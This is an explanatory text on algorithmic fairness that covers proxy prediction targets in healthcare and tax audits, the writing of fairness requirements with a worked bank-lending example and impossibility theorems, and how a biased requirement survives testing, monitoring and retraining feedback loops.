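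Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Average spending alone would not have revealed the gap, because Black patients in the sample were considerably sicker and cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540).

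To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above that percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions in the year being predicted, which no hospital knows in advance.

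For a more realistic test, the researchers then trained three new models that differed only in their prediction target and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
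| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others, so a manager comparing the first three columns could reasonably have chosen any of them. Yet the choice of model can nearly double the share of Black patients.

Doctors corrected very little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

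The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. At the researchers' suggestion, the researchers and the manufacturer tried replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That figure comes from existing records, and when the article appeared, the two groups were still working on a better target for a future version.

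The manufacturer's original choice to predict cost was normal for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A product that predicted illness instead would have looked worse by that standard.

### Whom the tax authority audits

Tax audits offer clearer examples of the other two routes. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits fewer than 1% of individual tax returns, and uses models to help choose which ones. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared two prediction targets on about 72,000 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had audited at random. One target was whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and the other was the amount understated. For each target, the paper simulated auditing the 0.644% of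 returns ranked highest, the average audit rate in those years.

In the random audits, high earners misreported more often than low earners, and by larger amounts. Yet when a model was trained to predict whether people misreported, it selected almost entirely people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth. Training the same type of model to predict the amount misreported shifted audits towards high earners and raised the tax recovered from $3.05 billion to $10.22 billion a year. It also raised the share of audits that found no significant error from 3.5% to 23.3%, so more people who had complied would be audited.

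Black and colleagues suggest that the first model passed over high earners because misreporting by low earners is easier to predict. In an invented example, 60% of high earners misreport, but nothing on their returns shows which ones, so the model gives each a score of 60%. Only 40% of low earners misreport, but a tenth of all low earners make a type of claim that is wrong 95% of the time. Those low earners rank highest, so if audits are scarce, no high earners are audited.

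Changing the target does not always remove the bias. The researchers also replaced the fixed number of audits with a budget of $125 million and picked the returns with the highest expected yield per dollar. Almost all the audits then fell on low earners, whichever target the model was trained to predict. The IRS audits many low earners by post and treats a failure to reply as an admission, which keeps those audits cheap. Audits in the top income group cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones.

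That calculation counts only the examiners' time as a cost. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used the agency's internal accounts and enforcement logs and got a very different result. They estimated that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners returns more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median income. If they are right, even an agency that cared only about revenue would have little reason to concentrate on low earners.

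The kind of underpayment a model looks for can also create bias. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not record race. The researchers inferred race from names and neighbourhoods. The gap is concentrated among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The main audit programme for these claimants looks for people who have claimed too much in credits.

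Elzayn and colleagues simulated that target and an alternative, total underpaid tax from any cause. They ranked returns both by a model's predictions and by the true amounts, as a flawless predictor would. The table shows the share of each group that the IRS would audit.

| Basis for selecting returns | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
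| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target from overclaims to underpayments reverses the disparity, while predicting overclaims perfectly only narrows it. The largest underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and who are disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants more often contain errors about which children a taxpayer can claim, and those errors lead to large cuts in credits. Because overclaims are unevenly distributed, a model that finds them accurately will still select Black claimants for audit more often.

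The IRS keeps its models secret, so all the rows except the first are simulations. But the row for predicted overclaims is close to the actual audit rates, which supports the view that the target explains much of the gap. There is also a policy reason for targeting overclaims, because the federal budget office lists these credits among the programmes most prone to improper payments. With perfect prediction, though, the average audited return would reveal only $9,595 in underpaid tax under the overclaims target, compared with $22,578 under the alternative.

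### How teams arrive at a target

Passi and Barocas studied how a company chooses a prediction target. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months in 2017 and did more than 50 interviews there. One project was for a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor or limited credit, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

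The staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some pointed to a person's salary, and others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so quality became "financeability", the likelihood that the dealer could finance the purchase. Because dealers approve loans by different rules, the task became predicting which dealer would finance which person.

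That required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared because they had little to gain. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence those decisions. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. The scores it had were only ranges, because the law barred it from getting exact scores without each person's consent.

The ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped. For example, one supplier used 476–525 and another used 451–500. According to market analysis and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the team reduced the task to predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

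Each step solved a practical problem, and at the end the team could still describe its goal as finding better leads. But the two versions of the task would have treated people differently. Matching people to dealers gives almost everyone a chance of reaching a dealer, while a cut-off at 500 can discard people some dealers would have financed. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. A model that learns from dealers' past decisions also learns their prejudices, and the cut-off might have introduced dealers to customers they would otherwise have ignored. The team did not openly debate the ethics of either version.

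The model never worked, so it disadvantaged nobody. Many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cut-off, and the model did barely better than chance on them. Free data on incomes by postcode did not help, and the team would have had to buy commercial credit data to find out whether it did. The company halted the project two months later. The case is good evidence of how a target can drift, but no harm was measured.

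More recent interviews suggest that this way of working is common. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked 15 data scientists in education and healthcare how they had chosen their targets. "Bricolage" means making do with whatever materials are at hand. The interviewees mostly started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. They weighed validity (whether the target captures the intended concept) against accuracy, simplicity, cost, and how easily the target would transfer to other places.

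The interviewees were more willing to compromise on validity than on accuracy. One decided whether to continue a project by whether the model scored at least 0.7 on a standard accuracy measure, but there was no minimum score for validity. Another, who was predicting complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney disease because heart disease was hard to predict and kidney disease was closely related to the blood measurements in the data. That project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter about a clinical tool. In a clinic, the same switch would direct help away from patients at risk of heart disease.

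The interviewee who used the 0.7 threshold also tried to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students, defining it as the gap between their school grades and the grades their test scores predicted. The measure was a good predictor of who stayed and graduated. But a student who works in the evenings or looks after a parent may get lower grades than their test scores suggest, and would be scored as having a poor work ethic. Predicting graduation well doesn't show that the target measures work ethic, because a job or a sick parent can also make somebody drop out.

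Guerdan and colleagues did not measure disparities between groups, so their interviews explain how teams come to accept a weak target, but not how often it causes harm. The researchers suggest that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before they start, so that they don't sacrifice validity while pursuing accuracy.

Technical training does not guarantee that people notice the problem. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise with 37 students on a graduate course, all of whom had studied machine learning. In the group that chose organ transplants, some students said the model would decide who should receive an organ, while others said it would predict who would receive one, which is all a model can learn from past hospital decisions.

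### When nobody has recorded the better target

A data scientist could reasonably choose to predict spending because patient records don't measure need directly. Counting chronic conditions doesn't fully solve this, because only diagnosed conditions are counted and people with less access to care get fewer diagnoses. Need is also a substitute, since the programme should go to the patients it would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs.

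People may also disagree about the goal. An insurer might say that the programme exists to save money, in which case cost measures the goal directly. Tax authorities want revenue, deterrence and fewer improper payments, and they can't determine from data which matters most.

No perfect target exists, but that doesn't justify using whichever one is convenient, because a team can still compare the candidates. Obermeyer and colleagues compared three defensible targets and found that they selected very different patients, all without a perfect measure of health. Their comparison is useful even to an insurer that only wants savings. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases some other costs, so avoidable costs fit that aim better than total costs do. Predicting avoidable costs instead of total costs also raised the share of Black patients among those selected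 from 14.1% to 21.0%.

Sometimes a team can measure the better target for a sample of people. The IRS cannot audit everyone, but researchers could judge each target against the results of its random audits, though these miss some evasion by the richest taxpayers. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees used pupils' performance in an early software lesson as a proxy for reading ability, because only a few schools had supplied test scores, and checked the proxy against those scores. To detect bias, a team has to check the proxy separately for each group, because it can work well on average and still fail for one group.

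Neither method can settle a dispute about goals. Someone with the authority to choose has to do that, and it helps if they can see who would be selected under each target. At CarCorp, gaps in the data largely determined the choice of target.

A team can also abandon the project. One interviewee had a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests accurately, and colleagues were keen to use it on every patient in a general clinic. But doctors had tested only people who already looked ill, so the data held little information about everyone else. The interviewee could not solve this problem and dropped the project.

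## What happens when fairness is left out of the requirements or badly specified?

A team can choose a sensible prediction target and still build a system that treats groups unequally. The target doesn't determine which groups the team compares, which errors it counts or how large a gap it accepts, so a fairness requirement has to specify them. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) defines fairness requirements as explicit, context-dependent and verifiable statements of how a system should treat people equitably. Making the statement verifiable is the hard part, because two testers who read it should reach the same verdict on the same system.

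Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two ethnic groups, A and B. If it lent to everyone, 500 people in A and 200 in B would repay. The difference might come from lower wages or less secure jobs in B, but the bank cannot change it.

### Missing, vague, wrong and conflicting requirements

Many teams have no fairness requirement. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), one developer said the team had never traded fairness against features because nobody had required fairness. If the bank's acceptance criteria cover only profit and processing speed, its testers could pass a model that refuses everyone in B. *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* (2021) argues that people often blame biased data or a flawed algorithm for unfairness that began with a missing requirement. The paper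 supports this with reasoning and an invented example, not measurements.

Other teams write a requirement that is too vague to test, such as "the system shall be fair". Boufaied and colleagues discuss a requirement that loan applicants be "treated fairly regardless of their financial background", which a developer could not test either. Taken literally, it is also wrong, because a bank has to look at applicants' finances, and the same paper lists credit scores and income as legitimate grounds for a decision. The writer may have meant that the bank should not refuse poor people who can afford the loan, but each developer and tester would have to guess.

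A precise requirement can still name the wrong groups, metric or tolerance:

- **Groups.** The bank compares men with women, and A with B, and finds that it approves 50% of each. If there are equal numbers of men and women in both groups, it could be approving 70% of the women in A and the men in B, but only 30% of the men in A and the women in B.
- **Metric.** One researcher told Boufaied and colleagues that a model trained on covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. At the bank, 800 of the 1,000 applicants in B would not repay. A model that approved a single repayer in B and refused the other 999 people would be right 801 times, and would pass.
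- **Tolerance.** The bank allows a gap of five percentage points in approvals. For a loan that it grants to 6% of A and 2% of B, people in A are three times as likely to get one, and the system still passes.

Finally, a sound fairness requirement can conflict with another requirement. The bank's lawyers forbid staff to record ethnicity, but under the fairness requirement, testers must compare approval rates by ethnicity. If nobody notices the conflict until testing, the team will probably drop the comparison because nobody will have collected the data.

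### Why deleting the protected attribute can fail

The bank might try to avoid this conflict by only forbidding the model to use ethnicity. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, similarly advised requirements engineers to identify the protected characteristics that an algorithm must not use, and suggested that data scientists could remove them from the training data. Alternatively, they suggested inspecting the trained model for influential features that might point to unacceptable discrimination.

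A ban on using certain attributes is easy to check and may sometimes help. An engineer told Boufaied and colleagues that a model became fairer after the team removed city and gender, but gave no figures.

A ban can fail because the remaining data still reveal who belongs to which group. Suppose 900 of the bank's applicants in B live in the north of the city, along with 100 of those in A, and that within each group, where people live makes no difference to whether they repay. Of the 1,000 northern applicants, 230 would repay (50 from A and 180 from B). Of the 1,000 applicants from elsewhere, 470 would. A model that uses only the postcode, and approves people from areas where at least 40% repay, will approve 90% of A and 10% of B. The gap in approvals is much wider than the gap in repayment, even though the model has no record of ethnicity.

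A ban also does not correct an uneven target. The care-management software and the IRS both produced racial disparities without any record of race.

Removing an attribute can make a system worse. One data scientist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed pointed out that gender and race might be essential in medical software. The normal range for haemoglobin, for example, differs between men and women, so a model without data on a patient's sex may misclassify the result.

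The bank can often resolve its conflict by keeping ethnicity out of the model's inputs and giving it to testers in a protected file used only to compare groups. Local law determines whether the bank may collect ethnicity at all, so the lawyers need to see the fairness requirement before they write the ban.

### Three fairness metrics at the bank

Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the bank approves an applicant, $Y = 1$ that the applicant would repay, and $G$ the applicant's group. Demographic parity means that the bank approves the same share of each group:

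$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = A) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = B).$$

Equal opportunity is the same condition applied only to people who would repay:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1,\, G = A) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y = 1,\, G = B).$$

Equalised odds requires this and the same condition for people who would not repay ($Y = 0$), so the bank makes each kind of error at the same rate across groups.

Even specialists mix up the names of fairness measures. Boufaied and colleagues correctly use "statistical parity" as another name for demographic parity in their introduction, but in their next section they describe the two as different measures that are hard to satisfy together.

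The table compares four lending policies. The first three assume that the bank knows exactly who would repay. The lottery figures are averages.

| Policy | Approved (A / B) | Repayers approved (A / B) | Non-repayers approved (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would repay | 50% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Best 350 in each group | 35% / 35% | 70% / 100% | 0% / 18.75% |
| Best 500 in each group | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 37.5% |
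| 350 in each group by lottery | 35% / 35% | 35% / 35% | 35% / 35% |

Lending to everyone who would repay satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, but leaves the two groups' approval rates 30 points apart. Approving the best 350 in each group closes that gap with the same total of 700 loans, but the bank then refuses 150 people in A who would have repaid and lends to 150 people in B who will not. The 150 in B may not benefit, since a default leaves them with debts and a damaged credit record.

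Approving the best 500 in each group satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity but results in 300 bad loans. Only the lottery satisfies all three metrics, and on average 455 of its 700 loans would go unpaid.

No better policy could have avoided this. If a share $p$ of a group would repay, and the bank approves a share $t$ of its repayers and $f$ of its non-repayers, then it approves $pt + (1 - p)f$ of the whole group. Equalised odds gives both groups the same $t$ and $f$. For the approval rates to match as well,

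$$(p_A - p_B)(t - f) = 0.$$

When the groups repay at different rates, this leaves only $t = f$, which means the bank is as likely to approve a bad risk as a good one.

The choice between metrics depends partly on how far the bank trusts its records. Equal opportunity makes sense if the main harm is refusing people who would have repaid, and if the bank can identify them. The case for it is weaker if the repayment records are distorted, for example if the bank charged people in B higher interest and so caused some of their defaults. Demographic parity does not rely on those records. Any fault in the target also carries over into metrics based on errors, so checking the care-management software against later spending would have revealed little.

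### When no realistic model can meet the requirement

A real bank cannot tell perfectly who will repay, and this creates another conflict. Its managers may want an approval to mean the same thing in both groups, so that the same share of approved applicants repay. Call that share $v$. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that it is tied to the error rates:

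$$f = \frac{p}{1 - p} \cdot \frac{1 - v}{v} \cdot t.$$

Suppose in each group the bank approves 80% of repayers, and 80% of the people it approves repay. In A it approves 400 repayers and 100 of the 500 non-repayers, so $f$ is 20%. In B it approves 160 repayers and 40 of the 800 non-repayers, so $f$ is 5%. To raise $f$ to 20% in B, the bank would have to approve 160 non-repayers, and then only half of its approved applicants in B would repay.

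If the groups repay at different rates and $v$ is the same in both, the bank cannot equalise both $t$ and $f$ unless it approves no repayers or makes no bad loans. Chouldechova was writing about tools that predict reoffending, and Boufaied and colleagues give the same example. If COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants, has equal predictive value for Black and White defendants, its error rates cannot also be equal.

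Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% repay.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

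All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, which here means they repay at the same rate. Either condition is enough, and the groups can differ in every other way. Nguyen and colleagues describe the impossibility theorem as if fairness needed both a perfect algorithm and identical groups.

These theorems concern exact equality, so the tolerance in the requirement matters a great deal. If 50% of A and 48% of B would repay, with $t$ and $v$ still at 80%, then $f$ is 20% in A and about 18.5% in B, and a tolerance of two percentage points would cover the difference. If the repayment rates were 50% and 20%, the difference in $f$ would exceed any tolerance that most people would call strict. A bank with even rough estimates of repayment can work out whether the conditions conflict before it trains a model. If it doesn't, the developers discover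 the conflict during testing, and whoever is under pressure to finish decides which condition to drop.

### Requirements that differ between people and change over time

*Understanding Fairness Requirements for ML-Based Software* (2023), by Luciano Baresi, Chiara Criscuolo and Carlo Ghezzi, brought this problem to a requirements engineering conference. Boufaied and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both draw on it heavily, citing it for the claims that fairness has no universal definition, that the right definition depends on the application, and that a system cannot satisfy every definition at once. Nguyen and colleagues also cite it for treating fairness as a core requirement rather than a property to examine after deployment, and for the view that requirements engineering has been neglected as a stage for addressing fairness. If these claims are right, someone has to choose a definition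 for each system, and that choice belongs in the specification.

*On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* adds that the choice may not last. Stakeholders disagree about what is fair and often understand their own requirements better once a system is running. What seems fair can also change when the resources to be shared change.

The paper's example is an online supermarket that starts with the requirement to treat all shoppers equally. During a pandemic, queues grow long, so the supermarket gives elderly shoppers priority from 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. on working days. When stock runs low, the supermarket limits everyone to 20 items per trip. The government then demands that health-related items be sold to everybody without restriction, which conflicts with both the item limit and the priority hours. Each requirement is reasonable, but the programmers cannot implement all of them as written.

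Even an agreed requirement leaves choices to the programmers. The paper shows two ways to give elderly shoppers priority. In one, the software removes an item from the basket of anyone under 65 during the priority hours, and in the other it sends that person out of the online shop. If the priority hours include noon, a 40-year-old nurse who can only shop then could stay in the shop under the first version but would be shut out under the second.

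The paper proposes software that adapts its behaviour as stock levels and requirements change. That could work for an item limit, which depends on stock. It is less suitable for deciding whether elderly people should come before nurses, because that is a judgement about whose need is greater. Adaptation also makes it easy to weaken a requirement. A bank that keeps missing its five-point tolerance could widen it to ten and call the change an adaptation. Recording who approved each change, and why, is therefore at least as important as being able to make changes.

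Existing tools may lead teams to use a definition of fairness that does not suit their system. *How Fair Are We?* (2024) found that most current approaches to automated fairness assessment do not let users define their own concept of fairness. The paper presents MODNESS, a tool that lets them do so and turns their definition into code for checking a system. Without a tool like this, a team in a hurry will probably pick one of the metrics its tool already offers.

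### What practitioners do

In an early study of how people who build machine learning systems handle requirements, Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, for about an hour each. Based on the interviews, they proposed "freedom from discrimination" as a new type of quality requirement, one missing from ISO/IEC 25010, the standard list of software qualities. They defined it as discriminating only on grounds that society and the law accept. The interviews also showed that data scientists chose the data and the measures of success, and one remarked that customers do not understand the performance measures. Four interviews are too few to show how common these issues are.

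Research has grown quickly since then. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) maps 126 papers published between 2017 and July 2023. Specification has the most challenges of the nine groups it identifies, including the difficulty of stating requirements concretely. The paper lists fairness among the qualities that are hard to measure, and reports that existing approaches lack ways to work out from the law which attributes a system must protect.

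The mapping study describes research more than practice. Of the 126 papers, 74 propose a solution, and most of these proposals still need testing in industry. The team searched for papers with "requirement" and a term such as "AI" or "machine learning" in the title, then followed up references. This method easily misses work on algorithmic fairness, which often discusses the same decisions without calling them requirements.

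Nguyen and colleagues looked instead at what organisations publish outside academic journals. In July 2025 they ran four Google searches and took the top 100 results from each. They kept the 65 pages that met their criteria and sorted 686 short passages from those pages by topic. Among the passages on managing fairness, 55 covered model training and techniques for reducing bias, 31 covered monitoring and evaluation, and 30 covered data. Only 14 covered requirements and policy.

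The passages on why systems violate fairness requirements have a similar emphasis. Biased or unrepresentative data account for 112 of them and the design of the algorithm or model for 48. A missing or badly written requirement is not among the five most common causes. This may be partly because asking why a requirement was violated assumes that there was one. The sample is also limited to English pages that Google ranked highly, and a long article can contribute many passages. What organisations do may also differ from what they write.

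Interviews give a closer view of daily work. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. They recruited participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and did not mention fairness in the invitation so as not to attract only people who already cared about it. The interviews lasted 26 to 60 minutes. The table shows some of the results. One person's answers could count under several headings or none.

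| What participants reported | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Derived fairness requirements from problems seen in the data | 10 |
| Quantified, formalised or documented fairness concerns as requirements | 3 |
| Had no official documentation of fairness requirements | 10 |
| Used no formal technique to promote fairness | 11 |
| Treated fairness as a core value when it competed with performance, usability or deadlines | 4 |
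| Left fairness out of those decisions | 16 |
| Put functional features before fairness | 16 |

Very few of the 26 participants measured fairness directly. According to the text and one table, 3 used explicit fairness metrics, 12 did little or no evaluation, and 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. Another table in the paper gives these numbers as 2, 8 and 16. At least 23 participants therefore had no explicit fairness metric and could not have checked a requirement such as equal opportunity, even if someone had written one.

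Some of what the study counts as fairness has little to do with unequal treatment of people. One participant turned a fairness concern into the requirement that a model predict traffic consistently across all road types. Another described a medical dataset as imbalanced because it contained more patients than healthy subjects. This imbalance is between outcomes and can exist even if every ethnic group is perfectly represented. Several participants worked in fields such as remote sensing and wireless communication, where a team may have good reason not to have a fairness metric.

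The study has other limits. Most participants worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, so the results may not apply to large companies with specialised staff for responsible AI. The interviewers explained fairness to people who did not know the term, which may have shaped later answers. The researchers found no differences between roles, seniority levels and regions and concluded that the weakness is industry-wide, but 26 people in 23 countries are too few to support that conclusion. The study does show that a team can be well aware of fairness and still have nothing written down to test. One participant, a data science manager whose team used several fairness metrics, said that fairness would lose priority unless somebody framed it as a product requirement.

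### Can a team know what fairness requires before it has data?

The ten participants who started from data problems might say they had no alternative. Boufaied and colleagues conclude that fairness requirements "emerge iteratively from the data itself", which suggests that it is unreasonable to demand them at the start.

This view has considerable merit. An engineer in Ecuador found that a model trained on American data repeatedly made mistakes about Black people there, which a workshop might not have predicted. Vogelsang and Borg cite an earlier survey in which engineers reported that they could not estimate or guarantee a model's accuracy in advance, and the gap in accuracy between two groups is at least as hard to foresee. The bank, too, needs estimates of repayment before it can tell whether its requirements conflict, so a tolerance of two percentage points set on the first day would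 be a guess.

But the bank's four policies all came from the same data, and no further analysis of those data could show which one is fair. The records may also contain little about the people who matter most. A bank learns whether somebody repays only if it lends to them, so if it has refused nearly everyone in B for years, it will have hardly any evidence about B's repayers. A team also can't analyse an attribute it never collected. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees said that tools exist to balance discrimination, but only for people who know beforehand which attributes to balance. Another complained that data protection law required the team to say what its model would need before building it, so the team has to make some decisions early.

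A team that waits for the data is also tempted to fit the requirement to the model. A consultant in the interview study described refining requirements according to how effective the model was. If the bank sees a gap of 12 percentage points before it sets the tolerance at 15, its model is bound to pass.

The objection is therefore strong for tolerances but much weaker for the rest of the requirement. Before collecting data, the bank can decide which groups to compare, which error does the most harm, who may settle a conflict and what information the testers will need. It can also set a provisional tolerance, revise it once it has estimates of repayment, and fix it before anyone sees the final model's results. A first version might read: "Of applicants who would repay, the share approved must not differ between A and B by more than five percentage points." To test that, the bank must find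 out whether some of the people it refuses would have repaid, perhaps by lending to a small random sample of them. It must budget for those loans before the project starts.

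## How does a biased requirement survive building, testing and operation?

Once a requirement is in the specification, most later work implements it. Developers choose data to suit the requirement and testers check the software against it, so a mistake in the requirement can go unnoticed even when everyone works carefully. The insurer's care programme gave all 200 places to group A although group B was equally ill, yet there were no errors in its code or data.

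### One requirement through eight stages

Suppose the insurer's specification reads: "The system shall list the 200 members with the greatest health needs, as measured by next year's spending." The bias comes from using spending to measure health needs. In this invented project, it could survive as follows.

| Stage | What the team carries forward | Who could notice | Why they may not |
|---|---|---|---|
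| Data specification | A request for insurance claims, without laboratory results or nurses' assessments | Data engineer | The claims are complete and match the request |
| Labelling instructions | A rule for adding up each patient's payments | Accountant | The totals agree with the ledger |
| Training objective | The smallest possible error in predicted spending | Data scientist | The error falls with each version |
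| Acceptance criterion | Predicted spending within 5% of actual spending in each group | Tester | Both groups pass |
| Threshold and capacity | A cut-off that fills 200 places | Programme manager | The manager plans by budget and staffing, and never sees another ranking |
| Interface and override rules | A "risk score", which nurses may overrule for anyone on the list | Nurse | Patients who just missed the list never appear on the screen |
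| Monitoring | A monthly chart of prediction error | Operations team | The chart stays flat |
| Change requests | Requests for newer data and smaller errors | Whoever approves changes | Each change improves the measure named in the specification |

None of the people listed in the table has to be careless or prejudiced for the biased requirement to survive. The manager unknowingly has the most influence, because the same model produces no disparity when there are 400 places.

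The wording also changes at the interface. A nurse who reads "risk score: 97" will probably take it as a statement about illness, although the number came from a prediction of spending. The American care-management software had the same ambiguity. Obermeyer and colleagues describe its stated goal as predicting complex health needs, but its scores predicted costs. Doctors considered only patients whose scores passed a cut-off, so they did not review sick patients who scored below it.

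Objections also become more expensive to act on. *ECHO*, a framework by Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali for anticipating harm from AI, notes that fundamental changes become harder as a project commits its resources. By the time a nurse complains, the insurer has paid for the claims data, the model and the staff training. The operations team may also have no grounds for reporting a problem. *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* points out that without an explicit fairness requirement, nobody checks fairness while the system runs.

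### Verification, validation and tests that inherit the target

The insurer's tester verifies the system against its specification by comparing predicted with actual spending, and the system passes. To validate the specification itself, somebody would have to show the list of 200 names to nurses who know the patients, or compare the list with a measure of illness.

Data scientists and requirements engineers use the word "validation" differently, which causes confusion. Suresh and Guttag (2019) explain in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that validation data in machine learning are a part of the training data that developers set aside to compare versions of a model. A data scientist can therefore truthfully report that a model has passed validation even if nobody has asked whether spending was the right thing to predict.

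More testing on the same kind of data cannot show whether the insurer's ranking is fair. Each test record contains a patient's claims, group and later spending, but not their need. A patient in group B who cost 6,000 could have 10 units of need and receive 600 of care for each, or have 6 units and receive 1,000 for each, as patients in group A do. If the first is true throughout group B, the ranking is unfair, and if the second is true, it is correct. The test records are identical either way, so the tester cannot tell the cases apart by any calculation, even with more records or a breakdown by group.

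Suresh and Guttag give an example of two colleagues who find that their models do worse for women. One is building a smile detector and solves the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other is predicting how suitable job candidates are from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. Collecting more women's records doesn't help, because the new ratings come from the same biased process.

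The American software would have passed a test of how accurately it predicted spending in both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, a difference of about 4%. Monitoring this accuracy in operation would only repeat the comparison with newer patients and would not reveal the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they linked the scores to health records, including laboratory results.

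### Accuracy after release

A model can remain accurate while its use harms people, even when it predicts an outcome that everyone cares about, such as survival. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that wants to give fewer patients radiotherapy near the end of life. The centre decides to treat those with the longest expected survival. But fast-growing tumours, which shorten life, respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre withdraws treatment from patients whom the treatment would help. The requirement should have specified expected benefit from treatment instead of expected survival.

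Suppose, using invented numbers, that the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones, and at first gives them all radiotherapy. Six months later, 50 patients in the fast-growing group and 70 in the slow-growing group are alive. Without radiotherapy, 20 of the survivors in the fast-growing group would have died, and none in the slow-growing group. Under the new policy, 30 patients in the fast-growing group and 70 in the slow-growing group are alive after six months.

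The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model gives a random survivor a better prognosis than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so the model has improved by this measure even though the policy caused 20 additional deaths.

A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual rates, would reveal a change, because the model predicted 50% survival for the fast-growing group and only 30% survived. But a model that helped doctors save patients would also become badly calibrated. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, that a model well calibrated both before and after it guides treatment has changed nobody's outcomes. A failed check may therefore mean that the model helped or harmed patients, and the operations team has to find out which.

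*High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for laboratories, advises departments to monitor outcomes for subgroups and to look for the root cause of a problem before retraining. At the insurer, retraining on last month's claims would reduce the prediction error but leave B at a disadvantage.

### When decisions become training data

Retraining creates a further problem when the system's decisions have affected the new data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. In the example, a hospital offers the machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model estimates a 9% chance for certain transplant patients, so they don't get the machine and they die. After retraining on data that includes these deaths, the model estimates a 0% chance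 for such patients.

The loop can also run the other way. If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will collapse and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on enough of these records could stop giving the warning. Both cases are illustrations, but *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a simulation on 130,000 intensive care admissions in which a model's influence on care reduced its accuracy over time.

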